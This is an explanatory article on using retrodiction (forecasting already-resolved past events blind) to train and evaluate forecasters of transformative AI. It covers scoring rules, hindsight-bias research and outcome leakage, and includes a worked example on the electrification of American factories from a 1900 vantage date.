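# Retrodicting past technology transitions as training for forecasting transformative AI

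## What is retrodiction practice, and why use it for AI?

A retrodiction is a prediction about something that has already happened, made without knowing or using the outcome. In retrodiction practice, forecasters train and test themselves by choosing a past date, called the vantage date, and looking only at information that existed by then. They estimate the probability of some later development and compare their estimate with what happened. Doing this as an exercise on questions that have already resolved is usually called pastcasting, and a few websites offer it. A backtest, or hindcast, tests a method in the same way. For example, a researcher applies a rule for extending trends to data up to the vantage date and compares the output with later events.

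The forecasts of interest here concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, however the systems work. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, is one that people use across the economy and that prompts further inventions. A technology can be general-purpose without being transformative if the total change it causes is smaller than an industrial revolution. Earlier general-purpose technologies are still the natural place to start looking for a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate (how often the event being forecast happened in those cases).

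Someone who in 2026 gives transformative AI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 may have to wait until 2050 to learn whether it did. Even if it arrives sooner, the forecaster may find out too late for the decisions the forecast was meant to inform. A single outcome would also teach the forecaster little, because a 40 percent forecast is compatible with either result. Judging whether to trust a person's 40 percent forecasts requires many such forecasts with known outcomes.

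Long-range forecasting is hard to study because the forecasts take years to check. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes the ideal study as a series of experiments on many methods and many questions, but each experiment would take at least ten years to report. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for forecasts at horizons of up to 25 years. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. More evidence on the long horizons followed in 2023.

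Why not simply mark the forecasts that earlier generations left behind? Open Philanthropy tried, and concluded that it could learn little of value from them. Some were precise enough to check, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Many were not. A 1964 forecast had "reliable" weather forecasts in use between 1972 and 1988, without a word on how accurate a reliable forecast is. Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, and in most cases nobody had recorded what a naive method would have predicted, so a reader cannot tell the hard questions from the easy ones. Retrodiction gets round these defects by taking only the outcomes from the past. The questions and the probabilities are new, so an organiser can word the questions precisely, insist on numbers and score them the same afternoon. (The definition of transformative AI has the same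 trouble as the weather forecast, incidentally. "As much as the Industrial Revolution" needs a measurable stand-in, such as a rate of economic growth, before anyone can score a forecast of it.)

Forecasters can also practise on short-range questions about AI, which resolve quickly. But according to *Introducing Pastcasting*, the announcement of one practice site, short-range questions often feel less important and may differ systematically from long-range ones. With retrodiction, a forecaster can take a vantage date of 1900, attempt a forecast thirty years ahead, and see the result in a minute.

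### Training, choosing a method, deciding whom to trust

People want three different things from the exercise, and evidence that it delivers one of them is not evidence that it delivers the others.

One use is training, in the hope that people who guess, see the answer and guess again will get better, as people often do in fields with quick feedback. *Introducing Pastcasting* contrasts this with calibration training, in which people practise attaching the right degree of confidence to their answers, often on trivia questions. Such drills leave out much of forecasting: choosing a reference class, extending a trend, thinking of considerations, investigating different views and judging which news sources to believe. To support the claim that practice helps, a study would have to show that people who practised forecast better on new questions than similar people who did not. Those questions should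 also concern AI, or something like it, over a similar time horizon. Rising scores during practice would not be enough, since people may just be learning patterns in the question set.

Another aim is to choose between methods, such as extending a trend or consulting a base rate, or between two versions of a forecasting program. This can work even if nobody's forecasting improves. FutureSearch, a company that builds an AI forecasting agent, has found that live tournaments make such comparisons hard. A season has a few hundred questions, and scores move with sports upsets and news cycles. By the time the results are in, the questions and competitors have changed, so nobody can rerun the last quarter with the old instructions. On resolved questions, the company can change one thing and hold everything else fixed. The comparison must show that one method beats another by more than luck would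 explain, on the same questions and with the same information, and that the ranking holds when both methods forecast events that haven't happened yet.

The remaining aim is to decide whose forecasts to trust. People who disagree about AI timelines often have no track record on the subject, and a retrodiction score might substitute for one. This would work only if people who do well on one set of past questions also do well on another set, and then on questions about AI. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, propose retrodiction tournaments for historians partly to learn which scholars and which approaches do better. Tetlock, a co-author, had found in his tournaments about the future that "hedgehogs", experts who explain the world through one big idea, did no better than random guessing, while "foxes", who draw on many ideas, showed modest foresight. Gill and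 colleagues leave open whether foxes are also better at predicting the past.

One of these can be true without the others. A novice might improve a great deal through practice and still forecast worse than an expert who never practised. A trend rule might do best in every backtest while the people who run it learn nothing. A tournament might reliably identify the best retrodictors even if nobody's skill ever changed, in which case it would be useful for choosing advisers but not for training them.

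### What "the probability in 1863" can mean

The simplest way to keep an outcome from influencing a retrodiction is to choose one the forecaster doesn't know. Gill and colleagues give the example of a historian who writes down what government papers in a closed archive will show, and how confident she is, before the archive opens. The political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did something similar when they published specific predictions about Soviet decision-making at the end of the Cold War before more archival material was released. Large events are harder to retrodict this way because everyone knows how they turned out. For example, it is unclear what it means to ask for the probability, on the eve of the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863, that the Confederacy would win the American Civil War. Since we know it lost, the probability can seem to be zero.

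On the more useful reading of the question, the probability describes a state of information. It is the odds one should give based only on what one could know about the world in June 1863. That makes sense even if the universe is deterministic, because nobody in June 1863 knew its exact state. On another reading, the probability describes chance in nature. An atom of uranium-235 had some definite chance of decaying last year, whether or not it did, and perhaps wars have chances in the same sense. How much randomness at the scale of atoms affects battles has long been unsettled, but a forecaster does not need to settle it.

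This still leaves open what to do about knowledge that is not a fact about 1863 at all. A person today has theories about what wins wars, or how new machines spread through an industry, that nobody held at the time. The usual form of the exercise restricts the facts to the vantage date and allows today's models. In symbols, write F for the facts available at the vantage date, E for the event, and m for a model of how the world works. The forecaster computes

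P(E) = Σ P(E | F, m) × P(m),

that is, she asks how probable each model makes the event given the old facts, and takes an average in which each model counts in proportion to her present confidence in it. The stricter form keeps the same formula but replaces the last term with the confidence that a well-informed person would have had in each model at the vantage date. Now the theories, too, have to be old.

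Market prices sometimes preserve an answer to the strict question, because investors set them using only the facts and theories of their day. Weidenmier and Oosterlinck (2007), in *Victory or Repudiation?*, estimated the chance of a Southern victory from the prices of Confederate gold bonds in Amsterdam. *Predicting Winners in Civil Wars*, a later paper, states the general idea that for typical government debt, the probability of repayment equals the probability that the borrower wins. Leaving aside interest and any extra return that investors demand for bearing risk, a bond that pays 100 after a victory and nothing after a defeat should sell for about 42 if investors put the chance of victory at 42 percent. Weidenmier and Oosterlinck found a chance of roughly 42 percent for the period before Gettysburg and the fall of Vicksburg, and about 15 percent by the end of 1863.

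A discussion of the estimate on the blog Overcoming Bias, titled *US South Had 42% Chance*, illustrates the difference between the two forms. Investors may have learned from Gettysburg how good the Union's generals were, which probably only battles could reveal, or how much industry matters in war, which an attentive person might have worked out beforehand. The quality of the generals as shown in July is a later fact, so neither form allows it in a forecast set in June. The importance of industry is theory. Someone retrodicting today may use it under the usual rule, but under the strict rule only if people in 1863 already had good grounds for it.

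Which form is better depends on the purpose. Practising with today's best models makes sense for a forecaster of AI, since she will use them in her real forecasts. But the theories that will make AI's course look obvious in fifty years do not exist yet, just as the theories that now explain the war did not exist for the Amsterdam investors. A good score earned by applying modern theory to an old technology therefore overstates how well anyone could have done at the time, and so how well she should expect to do now. Today's theories were also shaped partly by the events being retrodicted. If a historian believes that industry decides long wars partly because of how the Civil War went, she shouldn't count retrodicting the Civil War as evidence for that belief. This is overfitting, or tuning a model to the cases used to test it, and it is worse when there are few cases, as with large technological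 transitions.

### Why learning from history requires it

There is an argument that anyone who draws lessons from the past is committed to retrodiction already. It rests on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(model | events) = P(events | model) × P(model) / P(events).

The first term on the right is the probability that the model gave to the events before they happened. Without it, we can't make a revision. For example, the collapse of the Soviet Union vindicated economists who thought central planning could not work, but only to the extent that their model had made the collapse more probable, in advance, than rival models had.

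Hindsight bias, the tendency to see known outcomes as having been predictable, can keep a forecaster from learning which model to believe. Suppose one model of how technologies spread gives a 60 percent chance that most factories will adopt a new source of power within thirty years, a rival model gives 20 percent, and a forecaster considers the two equally likely to be right. If most factories do adopt it in that time, her confidence in the first model should rise from 50 percent to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75 percent. But if she asks the adherents of both models only after the fact, and each side says its model made adoption 95 percent likely, the two likelihoods are equal and her confidence stays at 50 percent.

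A "model" here can be an equation, a rule of thumb, or an intuition about which considerations matter, as long as someone can get a probability from it. The argument shows that judging models by history requires likelihoods that do not depend on the outcome, but not that people can produce them. One check is whether the models that perform best on past events also perform best on future ones.

### Scoring a forecast

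The commonest measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80 percent to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Had it not happened, the score would have been 0.8² = 0.64. Always answering 50 percent earns exactly 0.25, which makes a handy benchmark. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure.)

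The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. If a forecaster believes p and reports q, she expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is smallest when q equals p. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of its square, someone who thought an event was 70 percent likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and only 0.30 for reporting 100 percent. Open Philanthropy notes that some long-range forecasting studies that planned to check their results used rules that were not proper.

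The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. An 80 percent forecast scores −0.22 if the event occurs and −1.61 if it does not. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. If an event occurs to which one forecaster gave 1 percent and another gave 0.01 percent, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, and a forecaster who gave it zero probability scores minus infinity. That severity may be what one wants for rare and enormous events. The score also connects with the Bayesian argument. The scores of the two models of factory power differ by ln(0.6) − ln(0.2) = 1.10, which is the logarithm of 3, and the undecided forecaster ended up at odds of 3 to 1. *Introducing Pastcasting* describes a site that uses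 a relative version, in which users score zero for matching the original crowd's forecast and gain or lose as they depart from it. The rule stays proper because users' forecasts cannot change the crowd's part of the sum.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a person gives 70 percent to each of twenty events and fourteen happen, she is well calibrated at that level; if only ten happen, she is overconfident. An analysis of forecasts on two public websites, *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, describes overconfidence as very common among newer or less dedicated forecasters. A person can be well calibrated without being able to tell likelier events from less likely ones, an ability forecasters call resolution. If five of ten events happen, a person who gives 50 percent to each is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25.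 Another person gives 80 percent to five of the events, four of which happen, and 20 percent to the other five, one of which happens. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her resolution gives her a better Brier score of 0.16.

Even that gap of 0.09 is weak evidence when it comes from only ten questions. For a forecaster like the second one, luck typically shifts a ten-question average by about 0.08 in either direction, and it takes about a hundred independent questions to reduce this to 0.02. Scores from different question sets also can't be compared directly. Open Philanthropy points out that people who forecast the weather or sports may have better Brier scores than people who forecast new social movements simply because they chose easier subjects. A score is therefore most informative when compared with the score of another forecaster, or of a naive rule such as extending the last trend,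 on the same questions.

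## How is a blind forecast of past events run?

The easiest way to run a blind forecast is to take a resolved question from a forecasting website and give it to someone who never heard the answer. Sage, an organisation that makes practice tools for forecasters, built a website called Pastcasting for this. Its questions come from two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. Each question has a vantage date, the past date from which the user makes the forecast. Users who remember what happened press a button to skip the question, and Sage planned to show widely recognised questions less often.

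A user who doesn't know the answer can first research it with Pastcasting's own search engine, which returns only pages dated up to the vantage date. Those pages may include text added later, so the site also looks up the results in the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages as they stood on particular days. The archive is slow, and some users use the unchecked results instead. The user then enters a probability and immediately sees the outcome and their score. Friends can compete by answering the same questions at the same time. FutureSearch has built a similar exercise for AI agents, with 1,907 resolved questions and, according to Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, a frozen snapshot of the internet to search.

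Pastcasting scores a user against the crowd forecast on the original site at the vantage date. Suppose the crowd said 30 percent and the user says 45 percent. If the event happened, she gains ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.41. If it did not, the score compares the probabilities that she and the crowd gave to it not happening, 55 and 70 percent, and she loses 0.24, since ln(0.55/0.70) = −0.24. Moving from 30 to 45 percent therefore raises her expected score only if the event's real chance was above about 37 percent. If 45 percent was exactly right, her expected gain is 0.05, which is small compared with what she can gain or lose on a single question. She would need about 170 independent questions like this one for her expected average gain to be twice as large as the typical effect of luck on that average.

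Early users liked the idea but had complaints. One answered a first question, had to log in to see the answer, and then could not find the question again. Another found it hard to search for the kind of information he normally uses, and doubted that the site taught him more than ordinary forecasting did. A third found that the descriptions of two of the 30 questions he looked at gave away the result. This confused him because he had assumed the answers would be removed, so he thought what he was reading could not be the answer. Users can also pretend not to know an outcome. Sage relies on them to be honest, and recommends the site for training and for playing against people they trust.

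Partial knowledge can also mislead forecasters. The user who had trouble searching sometimes knew that an event had happened, but not that it had happened after the question's deadline. Nearly everyone has this problem with older technologies, because they know that railways, telephones and electric motors spread but have only a hazy idea of when. Metaculus also has no resolved questions from 1900, so anyone who wants to practise on the major transitions has to write the questions, collect the sources, and find another way to keep participants from knowing the outcomes.

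### Predicting what the archive holds

One solution is to predict what a closed archive holds. Gill and colleagues describe four ways for historians to do this. The least demanding is to add a paragraph or an online appendix to an ordinary article, with specific predictions about evidence that has not yet come to light, the author's confidence in each, and her reasons. Schweller and Wohlforth did this. The predictions remain untested until later scholars check them. A more formal option is preregistration, a practice borrowed from the sciences. The historian begins her research as usual but publishes her predictions before she visits the key archive or interviews the key witnesses.

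Scholars could also search existing books for guesses and check them against evidence that has appeared since. For example, at least one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively ceased to be an issue in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt formed a personal relationship. Documents from both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debts kept causing tension for decades. But these guesses can have the same defects as the old technology forecasts that Open Philanthropy tried to grade, and vague ones are easy to defend afterwards.

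The fourth approach, a retrodiction tournament, would produce enough predictions to compare people and methods. The organisers might collect documents that an archive has recently released and give participants some background, but not the documents. Participants would then predict what the documents show, either by choosing among a few answers or in their own words. The organisers would record each prediction along with the participant's confidence, reasoning and assumptions. The supply of material is steady because the National Archives in Britain keeps many government papers closed for twenty years, and historians tend to know which files are closed but not what is in them. The design follows Tetlock's forecasting tournaments of the 1980s and 1990s, which collected nearly 30,000 forecasts.

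All of this is a proposal, and Gill and colleagues report no results. A document tournament also differs from forecasting, because participants may use everything learned since the event except the documents. For example, a participant guessing what ministers decided at a closed meeting in 1956 can reason backwards from what the government did in 1957, which someone forecasting from 1956 could not do. The tournament therefore tests how well people infer hidden facts about a past whose later course they already know, and a person might be good at that without being good at forecasting.

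As part of their proposal, Gill and colleagues suggest that scholars with rival interpretations agree beforehand on which retrodictions matter and how to test them. This would work just as well for forecasts. Two people who disagree about how fast new machines spread could use, say, an engine maker's unpublished order books. Each would write down the sales they expected for every year, so neither could later claim that the records had fit their view all along.

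### Stories that stop halfway

Business schools and military colleges use decision-forcing cases to put students back before an outcome. The teacher tells a true story and stops at the point where a real person had to make a difficult choice. The students then propose solutions and defend them. At the Marine Corps University, some teachers address each student by the historical person's title and ask for orders. Teachers at Harvard Business School are more likely to ask what the student would do in that person's place. Afterwards, the teacher often reveals what the person decided and what happened, though some teachers leave students to find out for themselves.

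Some teaching cases take students through a series of decisions, a format that would suit technology transitions well. A forecaster could start in 1890, receive the news of the next five years, revise her estimate, and so on. But students usually produce only a decision and an argument for it, so an organiser who wants to measure forecasting has to ask for probabilities and score them.

Teachers who use case studies have learned that writing a case as a story tempts the writer to leave out details that complicate the plot, even when they mattered to the decision. Students then start guessing from the way the story is told, as readers of detective novels suspect the character who seems to have no purpose. To prevent this, teachers avoid standard formats, use documents that people wrote at the time for other reasons, and add irrelevant or misleading information. They also warn students that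 the historical decision was not necessarily the right one. Forecasters need the same warning, since a 20 percent forecast of something that happened may still have been the best one available.

If participants might recognise a case, the organiser can disguise it by changing the names, places and dates. For example, a battle can be moved to an invented country, or a company can be given a different product. Technologies are harder to disguise. Participants will recognise "a new way of transmitting power" that appeared in the 1880s. If the organiser also changes the physics and the costs, the case becomes fictional, and participants can no longer use what they know about physics or costs to forecast it.

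Another option is to choose events so obscure that they don't need to be disguised. *Predictive history classes* (dkl9, 2023) proposes that schools teach history this way. Pupils would study some events and the patterns behind them, then predict parts of other events they had never heard of. dkl9 argues that pupils currently learn to explain whatever outcome they read in the textbook. In a class like that, a pupil who could explain any outcome equally well would do fine with no idea which outcomes were likely.

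The author answered some of the readers' objections in a follow-up, *Problems with predictive history classes*. One objection was that nobody understands history well enough to predict unfamiliar events. The author suggests marking pupils against professionals, so that if historians get 30 percent of such questions right, a pupil who gets 25 percent is doing well. But he concedes that if even professionals score close to zero, marks will depend on luck. Another reader feared that teachers would pick examples that support their politics. Drawing examples from many places and periods would help, though the author does not know who would enforce this.

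Two other objections apply to adults practising on technology as much as to pupils. A modern summary of the situation before an event contains what historians later decided was relevant, so it may look quite different from what people saw at the time. The author suggests using only news from the period. Most of it would be biased, but so is the news that a forecaster reads today. The question itself can also give the answer away. A reader of the follow-up pointed out that a pupil who has studied history up to 1939 and is asked whether there will be a war in Europe can guess the answer from the fact that the teacher is asking. Few people would think to write that question for a year when war looked possible but did not come.

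A full course in predicting the past would be new, but parts of the idea are already in use. Northwestern University lists a history course in which students read predictions spanning 5,000 years, play scenario games, and review forecasts about Covid to understand how events looked as they unfolded. According to its description, the course may not make anyone a better forecaster.

### Factory power in 1920, seen from 1900

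The spread of electric power through American factories is a good subject for a worked example because good statistics exist and few people know the numbers, even though the story is famous. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) draws largely on the reports of engineers who were there. A typical factory of the late nineteenth century had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceilings. Leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The whole network turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the factory.

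A factory could replace its steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts, use motors to turn a shorter shaft for each group of machines, or remove the shafts and put a motor on every machine. A forecaster in 1900 had to judge how many factories would adopt motors in any of these ways, and how soon.

It would be useless to ask a participant today whether electric power succeeded, because she knows that it did. She probably doesn't know how far it had got by 1920, and the organiser can ask her that:

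> What percentage of the horsepower that drives factory machinery will come from electric motors in the US census of manufactures closest to 1920? Count every motor, whether the factory buys its electricity or generates its own. Leave out engines and water wheels that only turn generators.

The wording has to be this precise because a looser question about whether motors would pass one half by 1920 could resolve either way. The best figures are in a longer research report that Devine had written the year before, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, which has figures for 1919 but not 1920. In 1919, motors had 53 percent of the horsepower driving machinery. Many of them ran on electricity that the factory generated with its own engines, and counting only motors that ran on purchased electricity lowers the share to 31 percent. If the total also included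 the engines that turned the generators, which would count some of the power twice, the share of all motors would be 45 percent.

Horsepower here means capacity, or what the equipment could deliver at full load. Engineers in the 1890s already knew that giving each machine its own motor took more total capacity than driving a group with one motor, because the machines in a group rarely all need much power at once. Electricity's share of capacity may therefore have been larger than its share of the work done. The question writer doesn't have to resolve this as long as the wording specifies which share to forecast.

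A second question can ask in what year motors running on purchased electricity will first have more total horsepower than motors running on electricity from the factory's own plant. Devine puts this at 1917. Each participant gives a middle estimate, an early year and a late year. If the change happens at all, she thinks there is a 10 percent chance it comes before the early year and a 10 percent chance it comes after the late year.

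**The dossier.** If the vantage date is 31 December 1900, the dossier can include anything published by then. It should include Louis Bell's 1891 lecture, in which he gave $6 per horsepower per month as a common charge for running a motor and reported that small steam engines burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while the largest burned as little as 1.5. Motors were therefore usually cheaper for small workshops, while big plants did better with steam. The dossier should include both sceptics and enthusiasts. In an 1895 discussion, C. E. Emery considered a motor for every tool extreme, because grouped machines needed fewer and cheaper motors. In 1899, W. H. Tapley, chief electrician of the US Government Printing Office, reported savings and better output from individually driven presses, and thought large printers should consider them a necessity.

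Some of the material given to participants should point the wrong way, or nowhere in particular. By the end of 1900, companies were sending electric power up to 80 miles, which might matter a great deal to factories. Electric cars were also multiplying in the United States, France and Germany, but they later lost out to petrol cars. An organiser who includes the power lines and leaves out the cars steers participants towards the electrical technology that succeeded.

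For the same reason, building the dossier from extracts in a modern history is risky. Devine chose his quotations knowing which arrangement won. Taking every article on factory power from a few volumes of an engineering journal, including the dull ones, would be safer. Dates need checking too. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn said he was perfectly confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors, and a careless editor could easily include this among the views of "around 1900".

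The census figures need the most care. Motors supplied 0.3 percent of factory horsepower in 1889 and 4.8 percent in 1899, and a participant who sees both numbers can extend the trend. But nobody could use the 1899 figure until the census was published, so the organiser has to look up the publication date. If it falls after the vantage date, she can leave the figure out or move the vantage date later.

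**The forecast.** Before opening the dossier, participants write down anything they remember about the subject, and the organiser separately scores those who know the figures. It also helps to give some people the question without the dossier. If they do as well as the others, the scores reflect memory or luck rather than the reading. Participants then make an estimate, assume it is wrong, think about why, and make another. Gill and colleagues recommend this technique, called dialectical bootstrapping, to historians.

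Each participant gives the probability that the share will be above 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent, and her score is the average of the four Brier scores. The share was in fact 53 percent, so it was above the first three thresholds but not the fourth. Somebody who said 80, 50, 20 and 5 percent scores 0.23, barely better than the benchmark of 0.25. Somebody who said 95, 80, 45 and 15 percent scores 0.09. This is a form of the ranked probability score, which gives some credit for being close. The four answers still count as only one question when judging skill, because they all depend on how fast a single technology spread.

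If participants had the census figures for both 1889 and 1899, their forecasts can be compared with those of naive rules. A straight line through the two shares reaches 14 percent in 1919. An S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, reaches about 95 percent. In the usual form of this curve, the odds (motors divided by everything else) grow by the same factor each decade, so the calculation extends the roughly eighteenfold growth of the 1890s for two more decades. If each result is treated as a certain forecast, the line scores 0.50 and the curve 0.25. The second participant beat both, but she could hardly have done so by extending the trend alone, because she had to doubt that growth would continue at the rate of the 1890s while still expecting some growth.

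**The debrief.** The organiser now shows the whole series, calculated here from the horsepower figures in Devine:

| Census year | Horsepower driving machinery (thousands) | Share in electric motors | Share in motors on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5,848 | 0.3% | not recorded separately |
| 1899 | 9,853 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| 1909 | 18,563 | 24.7% | 9.0% |
| 1919 | 29,394 | 53.1% | 30.5% |
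| 1929 | 43,158 | 78.4% | 50.5% |

Participants who expected steam to shrink quickly may be surprised that the capacity of steam engines driving machinery directly rose by half between 1899 and 1909. It rose because factories as a whole were growing so fast, and by 1919 it had fallen only slightly. A manufacturer who saw record steam capacity in 1909 could have concluded that the old system was thriving.

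The debrief should also cover people's reasons, since a participant can reach a good forecast through bad reasoning. Someone might have said 50 percent because she expected motors to save a lot of fuel. Motors did usually save some, but fuel for generating electricity typically came to between half a percent and 3 percent of the cost of production, so even a large saving made little difference. ETHW's *How They Won the Market*, an article on the competition between motors and steam engines, likewise argues that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was established and had to offer something else. According to Devine, it mostly offered freedom in arranging the factory. Machines no longer had to stand in rows beneath a shaft, so managers could place them in the order of the work. A participant who gave this as a reason deserves credit beyond her score.

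### Why not ask whether it succeeded?

Asking whether a technology eventually succeeded doesn't test a forecaster's timing. A forecaster who expected electric motors to supply 14 percent of factory power by 1919 and one who expected 95 percent would both have said that electricity would succeed. Both would be scored as equally right, although a manufacturer of steam engines would have wanted to know which of them to believe. People who disagree about transformative AI often expect similar things at very different times, so practice on questions about eventual success would not help anyone choose between their forecasts.

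Asking for numerical estimates also makes hindsight less useful. A participant who knows that electricity won will estimate a higher share, but she can't tell from that whether the share was 30 percent or 80. She may also know that something happened and still misjudge the date by twenty years.

The word "succeed" also leaves the measure unspecified. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) starts from a puzzle about the economy of its day, when innovation seemed rapid but measured productivity grew disappointingly slowly. American factories had shown something similar during electrification. Devine reports that output per hour of work grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent afterwards. Output per unit of capital (buildings, machines and stocks) had been falling for decades. In 1919, when motors already supplied more than half of factory horsepower, it was less than half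 of its 1879 level. By 1929 it had risen about 50 percent from that low.

In 1919, a person asked whether electrification had succeeded could have said yes based on horsepower, or "not so far" based on the return on capital. An organiser can avoid this ambiguity by asking participants to forecast, from 1900, whether output per unit of capital will be higher in 1919 than it was in 1899. It was 30 percent lower, and the participants most confident about electric motors might well get the question wrong.

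## How does the known outcome leak into the exercise?

Outcome leakage happens when information from after the vantage date reaches the forecaster or the method. Most obviously, a participant may remember the answer, which is why Pastcasting has a button for skipping a question. Even a participant who remembers nothing depends on other people's hindsight, because someone who knew the outcome chose the question and the documents, and a search engine built long after the vantage date ranks anything else she finds.

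How much a leak matters depends partly on who gets it. If everyone in a tournament gets a hint of the answer from the question, all the scores will look too good, but the best forecasters may still rank highest. If only some participants notice the hint, or only one of two methods can exploit it, the ranking may also be wrong.

### What participants already know

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff tested whether people who know an outcome can set it aside. He gave students at two Israeli universities short accounts of unfamiliar events, including the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the account, the Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000 but fought bravely on ground that suited their raids, while the older British commanders had learned to fight on plains. The students estimated the probabilities of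 a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

One of the five groups read the passage alone. The other four each read it with an added sentence saying that a different one of the four outcomes had really happened, so three of them got a false ending. Students who read no ending gave a British victory 34 percent on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the average for a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 percent, although it never happened. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons the reported outcome gained probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For an event that happened, moving a forecast from 34 to 57 percent would improve its Brier score from 0.44 to 0.18.

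Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their answers still shifted towards it by an average of 9.2 points, not significantly less than before. The Gurkha war is weak evidence for this, because students who tried to ignore a British victory gave it 30 percent, almost the same as the 29 percent from students who read no ending. Fischhoff attributes this to sampling error, and the result rests mainly on the other three events. In a third experiment, students had to guess how people who did not know the ending had answered, and their guesses shifted towards it by 8.7 points. This third result is a concern for organisers, who know the answers and have to judge how hard a question will seem to someone who doesn't.

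Later research found moderate effects. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If judgements follow a bell curve, that puts a typical person with hindsight above about 65 percent of people without it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations, which they called small. Both analyses found larger effects for "almanac" questions, which ask for a fact such as the distance between two cities. A retrodiction question about a percentage in a census is much like an almanac question, so anyone who remembers the figure may find it especially hard to ignore.

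Attempts to replicate the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but attempts published in 2024 and 2025 failed. Because the pooled estimates draw on so many other studies, these failures cast more doubt on how large the bias will be in a given exercise than on whether it exists.

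People can also undo some of their hindsight bias. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had participants judge the probability of an outcome with hindsight, and then again as if they didn't know what had happened. Their estimates fell, but not necessarily to what they would have been without knowing the outcome.

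The best-known remedy is to argue for an outcome that did not happen. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe a study in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned which of several diagnoses was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been correct showed less bias than the others, though still some. Asking for too many reasons can backfire. People who struggle to think of a tenth reason take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened, so Roese and Vohs recommend considering two or three alternatives at most.

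Imagining a different outcome can also make the real one seem more inevitable, if doing so supplies a neat explanation for what happened. For example, a participant may reason that steam would have lasted if managers had cared less about how they arranged their machines. This gives her an explanation for steam's decline, which may leave her more certain that it had to happen.

Roese and Vohs call the remedy consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in studies that did not. Their comparison pools different remedies, so it could miss one that works. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias either. The earlier analysis linked it to less bias, but the later one, which defined experts more strictly, found no relation. These are good reasons to separately score participants who know the answer, even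 if they try to correct for it.

Knowing only the general course of history creates a different problem from reading the outcome itself, as Fischhoff's students did. A participant who knows that factories eventually switched to electricity, but not when, can correctly infer a better forecast without recalling the answer. Suppose a forecaster in 1900 thinks there is a 75 percent chance that motors will ever become the normal source of factory power and, if they do, a 40 percent chance that they will pass half of factory power by 1919. She should put the chance of their passing half by then at 30 percent. A participant today who has the same views about speed, but knows the switch happened, should say 40 percent. Motors did pass half by 1919, so the participant's Brier score is 0.36, which is better than the forecaster's 0.49.

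If a participant already knows that motors replaced steam, arguing for the opposite won't remove her advantage, because her knowledge is true and relevant to the question. Telling everyone the outcome at the start would remove it, but then the exercise would no longer test whether they would have expected motors to win.

Knowing the general course of history matters less when the question is narrow. Fischhoff's students presumably knew that Britain went on to rule India, but they couldn't infer from that how one mountain campaign ended. Those who weren't told the outcome thought a stalemate without a peace settlement was about as likely as a British victory.

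### What the question gives away

Knowing that a forecasting question has resolved can be enough to answer it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this logical leakage. It affects tests that draw their questions from forecasting websites and keep only those that have resolved. One such question was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" It could resolve "yes" at any time but could not resolve "no" until 2036, so anyone who sees it in a test run in 2025, and knows that it has resolved, can answer correctly without knowing anything about Sudan.

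The fact that a question has already been resolved can also reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test with a known answer, the answer must be no.

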